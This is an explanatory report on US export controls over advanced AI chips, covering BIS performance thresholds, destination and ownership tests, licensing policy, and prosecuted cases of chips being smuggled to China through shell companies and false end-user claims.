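# Perimeter Controls on Access to AI Compute: Enforcement, Monitoring and Circumvention

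## What a boundary around AI compute consists of

Perimeter controls on AI compute are the laws and checks a government uses to try to keep advanced AI computing power away from particular countries, organizations or people. Compute means the computing power used to train and run AI models. It comes from specialized chips, so the controls mostly concern who may buy, hold or rent those chips. The United States maintains the largest such boundary. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the same rules cover other countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

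Export law developed around goods that pass through customs. AI chips are such goods, but a company can also use them over a network from another continent. Enforcing the boundary therefore requires monitoring both shipments and remote access.

### From the designer to the remote user

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that performs huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which is most of what training or running a model involves. The best-known are the H100, released in 2022, and the newer Blackwell series, both sold by Nvidia, the American company that leads the market. Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on the AI industry, calculates that chips of the H100's generation sold for roughly $25,000 each outside China, based on Nvidia's revenue of about $100 billion from 4 million chips.

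Hardly anyone uses a chip by itself. Server builders typically mount eight H100s in one machine. Blackwell chips usually come in racks of 72, and analysts' estimates of the price of an early version range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million. A data center houses many such machines, together with the networking, storage, cooling and power supply they need. One current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A whole facility draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so one with 10,000 chips needs about 20 megawatts.

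Many companies handle an H100 before it reaches a user. Nvidia designs the chip, and TSMC, a contract manufacturer (or foundry) in Taiwan, fabricates it, as it does nearly all leading-edge AI chips. For the finest features, TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component, and TSMC joins memory and processor in one package. The finished chip then goes into a server, usually built by a company such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo.

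The supply chain is narrow up to this point and then branches out. Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server builder, while others buy from a reseller, which gets its stock from a distributor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) counts only a few major distributors, notably TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but describes the resellers below them as a diffuse network of smaller firms worldwide. Nvidia and the server builder are not liable for where chips end up after a reseller sells them, unless they had grounds to know that the reseller meant to divert the chips.

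The last link can be a rental instead of a sale. A data center's operator can keep the chips and rent out their computing power, as cloud companies do. The usual legal term for this is remote access. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, describes it as using the computing power of chips in another company's data center without receiving the hardware, software or technology. The chips' owner and user are then separate parties, often in separate countries. Epoch AI has to estimate ownership and use separately, and the figures in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* cover the compute that AI developers use, whoever owns it.

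Some chips reach their users through a shorter supply chain. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, with the chip company Broadcom, which handles the physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Most TPUs have gone straight into Google's own data centers, which leaves few opportunities for the hardware to be diverted, though Google also rents TPUs to outside customers.

### Why governments chose compute

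A government that wants to limit another country's AI development could try to restrict data, algorithms, trained models or computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists the properties that make computing power the most practical target. It is detectable, because large training runs need physical installations that draw a great deal of electricity. It is excludable, because a supplier can refuse to sell someone a chip. It is quantifiable, because it can be measured in operations per second, which lets a regulator set a numerical threshold.

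Trained models are much harder to fence in. A model is a file of numerical values, called weights, and anyone who holds a copy can make another. An algorithm is an idea, and can travel in a published paper or an engineer's memory. The United States did for a while have a control on model weights on its books, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The government never enforced that rule, and its replacement of November 2026 removed the control on weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) recounts. (The firm writes of "Super Intelligence (SI)" model weights. US government documents of late 2026 use that name for what is commonly called AI, with no implication of abilities beyond the human.)

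Concentration among producers also makes exclusion easier. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66% of their computing capacity. A government with influence over Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and three memory makers therefore has influence over most of the world's supply. Customs and production records collected on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page indicate that, since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Export controls are only one cause of that gap, since American companies have also been by far the biggest buyers.

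Ansari does not think the advantage is permanent. Better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, developers can spread a training run over several sites, and manufacturing may become less concentrated. Huawei already makes its Ascend chips, which made up roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025, through a production chain separate from Nvidia's. Excludability also weakens further down the supply chain. TSMC makes advanced chips for a small number of designers and can vet each of them, but nobody has that much control over a server that a reseller bought from a distributor and stored in a warehouse abroad.

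### BIS, its regulations and the Entity List

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, is in charge of the American boundary. It writes and enforces export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its main authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

BIS exercises that authority through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which set license requirements for certain goods, software and technology, depending on the destination, user and use. The EAR sort controlled items into numbered entries, including 3A090 for advanced AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The regulations still apply after an item leaves the United States, both when someone ships it from one foreign country to another (a reexport) and when it changes hands within a foreign country (an in-country transfer). A reseller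 in Asia with no American owners can therefore break US law by selling a server to a restricted customer without a license.

A license is the government's permission for an otherwise forbidden transaction. BIS decides on applications together with other agencies, and the EAR set the policy for reviewing them. Under a "presumption of denial", the agencies reject an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application without that presumption. A change in review policy can matter as much as a change in the list of controlled goods. In January 2026, BIS moved one class of chips bound for China from the first policy to the second without lifting the license requirement. Across all dual-use goods, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*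 for fiscal year 2025.

Country rules are coarse, and BIS supplements them with the Entity List, which names organizations that may not receive controlled items without a license. BIS added 142 names in 2025. It usually refuses licenses for listed companies, but how often it does so varies between administrations. In the last three quarters of 2025 it granted 16 new ones, mostly for situations such as winding down a business in a sanctioned country. By BIS's count, the previous administration had granted more than 2,100, most of them for the Chinese companies Huawei and SMIC. BIS presents this comparison as a credit to its current leadership, but the difference also means that a listing alone is a poor guide to how much a company can still buy.

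### Measuring compute

To restrict powerful chips and leave ordinary ones alone, BIS needs a measure of power. BIS rewrote entry 3A090 in October 2023, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), and the technical notes to that entry define the measure that the rules now use, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

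A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Engineers count this as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number.

Lockwood's hardware reference notes list the H100's peak speed as about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates. The formula then gives 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, about 989.4 trillion operations per second, and the result is almost the same, at 989.4 × 16 = 15,830. The formula includes the bit length because halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's speed, so under a limit on speed alone, the same chip would count as two different products depending on the number format.

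TPP is easy to overstate by a factor of two. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second, with an asterisk because the number assumes sparsity, a technique that skips part of the arithmetic when a network's values contain zeros in a regular pattern. Nvidia says sparsity doubles the standard rate. TPP uses the standard, or "dense", rate, so putting the datasheet number into the formula wrongly gives 31,664.

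TPP does not account for memory. Nvidia's H200 is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory, so the two have the same TPP, although the H200 is better for work in which the processor would otherwise wait for data. To compensate, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP. Regulators can also add up the TPP of many chips. The November 2026 rule on remote access uses a total of 12 million, or about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. That many chips would fill fewer than a hundred eight-chip servers.

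Researchers who estimate national stocks or smuggled quantities mostly use a different unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies that ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the H100's rate, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. For most chips, dividing TPP by 15,832 gives nearly the same ratio. In January 2026 the world's cumulative stock exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and the capacity sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months.

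Both measures are based on specifications, and real performance can differ from those. Using an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute as usually measured had grown 2.6-fold. A count in H100-equivalents is useful for comparing quantities of hardware but is a rougher guide to what the owner can do with that hardware.

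### Where, who and what for

Suppose a US company lawfully exports a server to a data center in Malaysia. To tell whether the export is still lawful a year later, a government needs to know where the chips are, who is using them, and for what. Avellar and Grunewald divide the available checks into end-location, end-user and end-use verification.

A server's location can be allowed even when its user or use is not. If the server has been moved to China, its location is wrong, and its user and use probably are too. But if it is still in its rack and the company renting it is headquartered in Beijing, an inspector who counts the machines and checks their serial numbers would find nothing wrong. Use can also vary while location and user stay the same. The November 2026 rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops use to suggest products, so whether a Chinese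 company's rented chips require a license can depend on the program it runs on them.

Of the three kinds of check, Avellar and Grunewald rate those on location highest. They rate three location checks as highly effective: visiting the site, demanding at short notice that the owner send back a randomly chosen chip, and measuring how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a known place. They rate no check on users above medium, and of their two checks on use, they rate one medium and the other low. Their high ratings for location should be treated with some caution, since nobody yet uses the second or third method to verify export controls. The ranking still makes sense, because a chip is always in one place, while its user can change from one hour to the next and its use is visible mainly to the people who run the software.

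### Rule, detection and consequence

A boundary around AI compute needs enforcement as well as legal rules. Ansari observes that chip export controls presuppose the ability to verify users and uses after the sale, notice diversion through third countries, and keep restricted parties from getting equivalent compute through the cloud. The controls do not themselves provide these abilities. Someone has to detect possible violations, and Avellar and Grunewald add that detection achieves little unless it leads to an investigation and, if a violation is confirmed, a penalty.

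A criminal case from March 2026 involves all of these elements. US prosecutors accuse three men linked to the server builder Super Micro of conspiring to export $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. The rule clearly required a license for such exports. According to the indictment, detection failed because inspectors looking for the servers saw non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers. The consequence depends on a court, which has not yet ruled on the charges. BIS has limited means of finding such schemes on its own. In fiscal year 2025 it completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, covering every kind of controlled product.

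A boundary around AI compute starts with rules, which define what counts as evasion. People evade them by diverting hardware or by renting compute. Countering diversion requires checks on buyers, inspections of data centers and methods of verifying a chip's location. Estimates of how many chips still reach China are the best available test of these measures. When compute is rented, the hardware stays where it is, so cloud companies have to identify their customers and monitor what they do. Investigators, courts and the governments of intermediary countries enforce both kinds of control, and their willingness to act determines the consequences of a detected violation. Export control authorities have decades of experience with physical goods but much less with services delivered across borders as data.

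## How the rules decide who is outside the boundary

An exporter of AI servers has to check each order for the power of the chip, its destination, where the buyer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, whether a government list names any of the parties, and what the buyer will use the chip for. Any one of these legal tests can trigger a license requirement. BIS has rewritten most of them since October 2022, often because companies had found lawful ways to supply Chinese customers with much of the same computing power. The tests apply only if US law covers the chip, which is not obvious when a factory in Taiwan made it.

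### How US law reaches chips made abroad

Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* (2024) lists four grounds for US jurisdiction over a product. A product is covered if it is of US origin or is being exported from the United States. A foreign-made product is also covered if it contains more than a minimal share of American content (normally 25%, or 10% for sanctioned destinations), or if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or production equipment.

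That last ground, the foreign direct product rule, matters most for AI chips. Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* (2024) explains that the rule can cover a product with no American parts if the maker used American software or technology to produce it, or produced it in a plant whose essential equipment is American. Chip designers rely on American design software, and foundries such as TSMC use American machines for several production steps, so the rule can reach practically every advanced AI chip. BIS introduced a version for advanced computing in October 2022. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS kept that version's worldwide scope in its November 2026 revision of the chip rules to retain jurisdiction over chips inside foreign-made products.

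Companies can easily overlook the rule. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that Bosch, the German engineering company, settled a case in June 2026 over about $72 million of sensors and automotive software it had supplied to Huawei, which is on the Entity List. Two German subsidiaries had produced the goods, but Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that their plants depended on equipment and microcontrollers derived from American technology. BIS attributed the violations partly to a small compliance team that lacked the expertise to deal with the rule.

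The United States even claims some authority over chips that Chinese companies design. In May 2025, BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. BIS can do little to enforce this inside China, but a company elsewhere that does business with the United States has reason to take the warning seriously.

### The performance thresholds and the chips designed around them

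The first chip controls, in October 2022, accompanied a change in American policy, which had been to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. Jake Sullivan, then the national security advisor, said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some technologies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022).

Under the 2022 version of entry 3A090, a chip needed a license for export to China if it met two conditions. Its processing performance, which BIS calculated in essentially the same way as today's TPP, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. BIS included the second condition because developers train large models on many chips that constantly pass results to each other. Nvidia's A100, the leading chip of the previous generation, scored 4,992 and had a link speed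 of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it only just met both conditions.

Nvidia responded by slowing the links. The A800 was an A100 with a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second and the same arithmetic performance. The H800 was an H100 with slower links and the same TPP, more than three times the limit. Nvidia could sell both to China without a license. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate for them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, reported training its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800s.

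In October 2023, BIS dropped link speed as a criterion and adopted performance density in its place, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule took effect on November 17 of that year. It defines the measure as follows:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the calculation counts only silicon made with relatively advanced processes. Density matters because a seller could otherwise cut a powerful chip into smaller ones, each below the TPP limit, and the buyer could install more of them. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 limit. But it would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4, the same as the whole chip's.

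The 2023 thresholds for data center chips have two tiers:

| Tier | A chip falls into it if |
|---|---|
| Upper (3A090.a) | TPP is at least 4,800, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | TPP is at least 2,400 but below 4,800 and density is at least 1.6 but below 5.92, or TPP is at least 1,600 and density is at least 3.2 but below 5.92 |

Lawyers call the lower tier the "gray zone". An exporter could ship a chip in this tier to China without a full license application, but had to notify BIS first, and BIS could then require a full application.

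The new thresholds covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. This is just below both versions of the lower tier, because one requires a TPP of at least 2,400 and the other a density of at least 3.2.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Over | Over |
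| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Under | Over |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Under | Under |

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, but its memory is faster, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. TPP doesn't count memory speed, so it greatly understates how well the H20 runs trained models. Despite the chip's low score, the government notified Nvidia directly in April 2025 that the H20 would require a license. By July, Nvidia was reporting that officials had assured it licenses would be granted.

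A chip designer can work out from a published limit exactly how much performance to remove. BIS took about a year to respond to the A800 and more than a year to respond to the H20. It could act faster with less precise rules, but sellers would find it harder to know in advance what they may ship. The notification requirement and individual letters like the one to Nvidia are compromises, because they let BIS stop a particular chip without first rewriting the thresholds.

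### Destination

A chip above the thresholds needs a license only for certain countries. In 2022 the requirement applied to China. A year later BIS extended it to 43 countries in EAR groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). BIS had seen Chinese entities using third countries to divert or gain access to restricted items, according to Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors* (2023). BIS reviews applications for D:1 and D:4 countries with a presumption of approval, so the license mainly lets it see who is buying.

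Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were not in any of these groups. They became some of the largest importers of American AI chips, out of proportion to their economies (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). Some of those chips served Chinese customers remotely, and others were probably diverted to China.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the outgoing Biden administration published on January 15, 2025, would have covered these countries by requiring a license worldwide. Jones Day's *New Export Control Rule Regulates Global Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the rule as combining controls on destination, volume and end user. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first tier contained close allies, which were exempt from licensing. The second contained most of the world, and BIS would presume approval there up to a quantity limit, which for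 most of these countries was roughly the equivalent of 50,000 H100s over three years. The third contained China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and kept the presumption of denial.

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies with new requirements and damage relations with dozens of countries by placing them in the second tier. But BIS had no replacement ready, and the rule's text remained in the EAR for another 18 months.

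Lawyers were unsure of the legal effect of an announcement in a press release. On May 12, 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The office cannot make BIS enforce anything, so the finding had little practical effect, but it added to the confusion, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*.

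BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule through an interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The general license requirement again applies to the D:1, D:4 and D:5 countries, except those that also belong to certain groups of close partners. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it considers the risk of diversion unacceptable. The requirement for these five applies whatever the buyer intends to do with the chips. BIS reviews applications case by case, considering how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*.

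Under a broad exception for American companies, exporters that file monthly reports with BIS need no license if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Large American cloud companies can therefore keep building in Malaysia, while their local competitors have to apply for licenses. The Secretary of Commerce can designate more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security advisor. The details could still change because BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027 (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

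In July 2026, BIS moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, one of the groups of close partners, citing its military cooperation with the United States. Under an arrangement specific to the UAE, chips bound for the country still need a license unless the transaction involves only preapproved entities, according to Holland & Knight. The UAE government and certain companies already have that approval, and BIS presumes approval for other applicants. BIS has feared diversion of chips from the UAE, but the United States also supports the country's data center projects.

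### Headquarters and ultimate parent

Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is headquartered in one of those places. This applies wherever the chips are delivered. If only the destination counted, a Chinese company could open a subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur and order its chips there.

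The AI Diffusion Rule accidentally put this requirement in doubt. It moved the part covering the more powerful, upper-tier chips to another section of the EAR, where it became part of the new worldwide license requirement. The May 2025 announcement that BIS would not enforce the Diffusion Rule made no exception for provisions the rule had merely moved, so exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied.

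BIS took more than a year to settle the question. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, states that exporters still needed a license because the headquarters test was older than the Diffusion Rule. The policy of non-enforcement covered only sales to companies without a headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), issued on June 17, adds that the guidance covers both the chips and servers or other products that contain them.

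The amount of hardware Chinese subsidiaries bought during that year is unknown. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that Nvidia's most advanced chips might have reached them in places such as Malaysia. BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centers that already had such chips to keep using and servicing them until further notice, but it did not define the term.

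Exporters had less protection. BIS treats the license requirement as having applied throughout, and its guidance referred exporters to the procedure for voluntarily disclosing violations. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) advised companies that had read the pause as a general relaxation to review their recent sales. BIS can also enforce the requirement through strict liability, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, which means it can penalize an exporter without proving that the exporter knew who the buyer's parent was.

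To apply the test, the exporter has to trace a chain of ownership. The test also covers more than the company that receives the chips. The EAR refer to chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, and BIS maintains that this wording has always included orders in which such a company is the real purchaser behind another buyer. In November 2026, BIS applied the same phrase to some rentals of computing power.

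### Named entities and their subsidiaries

A company in any country can be placed on the Entity List. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense (now War), Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury departments decides who is on it. To list an organization, the committee needs specific facts that give reasonable cause to believe it threatens US national security or foreign policy interests. The committee adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, according to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025). The list changes unevenly. BIS added no names in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier.

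A list of names does not stop a listed company from buying through a legally separate subsidiary. BIS tried to correct this with the Affiliates Rule of September 30, 2025, which automatically extends the Entity List's restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own by 50% or more, directly or through other companies. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a business owned 30% by one listed company and 20% by another, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) illustrates. Control alone does not bring a business under the rule, so a business is not covered if a listed company appoints most of its board but holds only 40% of its shares.

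The Affiliates Rule was in force for about six weeks. BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended its restrictions on exports of rare earth minerals. The rule was due to return on November 10, 2026. The day before, BIS extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, the date to which the two governments had also extended the truce, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS has given no substantive reason for the extension, but Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) connects it to the exchange over rare earths. Unless BIS acts again, the restrictions will return automatically when the suspension ends.

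Suspending the Affiliates Rule leaves a smaller gap for advanced AI chips than for most other goods, because a subsidiary of a listed Chinese company still fails the headquarters test wherever it is located. The rule would matter more for chips below the performance thresholds, to which the headquarters test does not apply, and for subsidiaries of listed companies from outside the arms-embargoed countries. The 80 entities that BIS listed in March 2025 included such companies in the UAE, South Africa and Taiwan.

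### End use

An order that passes every test so far can still need a license because of how the buyer will use the chips. The EAR restrict exports for military and military-intelligence purposes in certain countries, and for nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. These end-use rules can cover ordinary products, unlike the thresholds in entry 3A090.

Mondaq's *Expanded Export Controls On Doing Business With China* (2022) explains that the October 2022 rules added a control on any item under US jurisdiction that is for use in a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system with a total speed of at least 100 quadrillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers, or 200 quadrillion with 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet. A chip that is too weak to need a license by itself can therefore need one if it is going into such a system.

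These controls depend on what the exporter knows, or should have worked out from warning signs, so they are harder to apply than a performance threshold, which anyone can check against a datasheet. In November 2026, BIS added an end-use control for data centers that provide Chinese companies with more than a certain total of computing power.

### Licenses for H200-class chips

Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed license applications for some advanced chips going to China case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within those limits, with the same TPP as the H100 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X is closer to them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. The TPP limit is more than four times the TPP of 4,800 at which BIS begins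 to require a license.

The Bureau of Industry and Security attached a long list of conditions. They include:

- **Supply:** Exports must not delay orders from American customers or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them.
- **Volume:** The total computing power of a given product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
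- **Testing:** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment there and confirm the chips' specifications.
- **Users:** The recipient must have KYC checks that keep military users and listed companies from gaining remote access, and the applicant must give BIS a list of intended remote users in eight countries, including China and Russia.
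- **Trained models:** A recipient that rents out the chips may not pass models trained on them to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

The policy applies only to exports from the United States. Taiwan produces most of these chips, so they have to enter the United States before they go to China. On entry, they incur a 25% tariff that President Trump imposed at the same time as the policy. Baker McKenzie (2026) links both measures to the president's December 2025 announcement that the government would receive 25% of the revenue from such sales.

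BIS or a laboratory can check the conditions on testing and volume before the chips leave. The conditions on users rely on the recipient's own screening, and American officials have had trouble conducting inspections in China. In 2022, BIS tightened its policy on uncooperative governments after China reportedly kept refusing to schedule checks promptly, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls On China* (2022).

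The January rule let a company in Shanghai apply for H200s under case-by-case review, but its subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial for the same chips. According to A&O Shearman, the November 2026 rule provides case-by-case review of some lower-performance chips both for deliveries to China and for companies headquartered there, which may have narrowed the difference.

### One order, three buyers

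Suppose an American supplier receives an order in December 2026 for 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, for a data center in Malaysia. Each chip has a TPP of about 36,000, far above both the 4,800 threshold and the limit for H200-class treatment. The supplier is exporting from the United States, so US law applies. None of the parties is on the Entity List, and no one plans a military use.

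If the buyer is an American company, the supplier can ship the servers without a license. Malaysia is one of the five countries added in November, but the exception for US-headquartered recipients applies as long as the supplier files its monthly reports. The exception does not cover the new data center control, so the supplier will need a license if the American company intends to rent more than 12 million of the order's about 28.8 million TPP to Chinese customers.

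A Malaysian company with no foreign parent needs a license for the same servers, and BIS will decide case by case. BIS considers the company's own record, as well as Malaysia's export controls and cooperation with the United States.

If the buyer is the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, the order fails both the destination test and the headquarters test. BIS applies a presumption of denial, so a refusal is likely. The building, country and hardware are the same as in the other two cases.

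The answers would have been different in earlier years:

| Buyer in Malaysia | December 2024 | December 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | No license | License requirement on paper, not enforced | No license, but monthly reports |
| Malaysian company | No license | License requirement on paper, not enforced | License, case-by-case review |
| Chinese company's subsidiary | License | License, though exporters were unsure | License, presumption of denial |

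## How restricted chips are physically diverted

Whether a shipment needs a license often depends on the customer, so most known diversion begins with a lie about who the customer is. A company the supplier is allowed to serve places the order and says that it, or another permitted customer, will use the chips. The chips then cross one or more borders and reach a reseller or user in China.

Public knowledge of these routes comes mainly from prosecutions in the United States and Singapore, and from trade and procurement records that researchers have searched. Both sources overrepresent schemes that left evidence. Most defendants have not yet stood trial, so the accounts of their schemes are mostly prosecutors' allegations.

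### Small orders through shell companies

A sale inside the United States is not an export, so the supplier doesn't need a license for it. CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, an opinion piece by an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, criticizes this as a gap in the law, because controls meant to stop chips from leaving the country don't stop Chinese firms from buying them there. At this stage the main safeguard is the supplier's own screening.

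That screening failed in the main case of Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation that became public on December 8, 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

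In the first deal, which The Wire China describes, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards from Lenovo for $10.8 million. A baseboard connects up to eight chips, so the price was about $22,500 per chip if the boards were full. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the user was in the United States, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. The compliance team apparently relied on Hsu's statement.

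The next check comes when goods leave the country, and it starts with the shipper's paperwork. Hsu and others misstated what the goods were and who would receive them. A courier flew the Lenovo boards from New York to Singapore and then to Hong Kong. Prosecutors allege that in a related scheme, people working for Fanyue "Tom" Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, replaced Nvidia's labels with ones naming a company that did not exist. The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts, which would give customs officers little reason to ask for a license.

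Federal authorities detained some goods, and prosecutors accuse Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, of discussing a false story to get them released. In total, the government seized over $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. It has charged Yuan and Gong with conspiracy. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison and was due to be sentenced on February 18, 2026. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes that on the day the case became public, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China.

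Prosecutors describe a similar scheme in Florida, where two men allegedly set up a fake real estate company in Tampa to ship chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that 400 A100s got through between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s. Screening is supposed to catch buyers like this, since a real estate company has no obvious use for hundreds of AI chips.

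Sellers' compliance checks sometimes block attempts to divert chips. In October 2023, Tommy Shad English of Atlanta allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them containing chips that required a license for export to China. English and two partners had allegedly faked documents naming end users in Thailand. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also fell through. In March 2026, US authorities accused the three of conspiracy. An order that large from an obscure buyer raises suspicion, and the largest known cases involve buyers with a more believable need for thousands of chips.

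### Large orders and the Singapore fraud case

Suppliers expect a cloud company to place large orders and have unfamiliar customers, so a fake one is harder to spot than a fake real estate company.

Singapore's prosecutors allege that several companies made claims of this kind to Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which compiles reported smuggling cases, lists about $250 million of chips for the Aperia group of companies and $140 million for Li Ming, a Chinese national. Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would hold the servers and lease them to others. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, three Aperia executives are charged with conspiring between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user.

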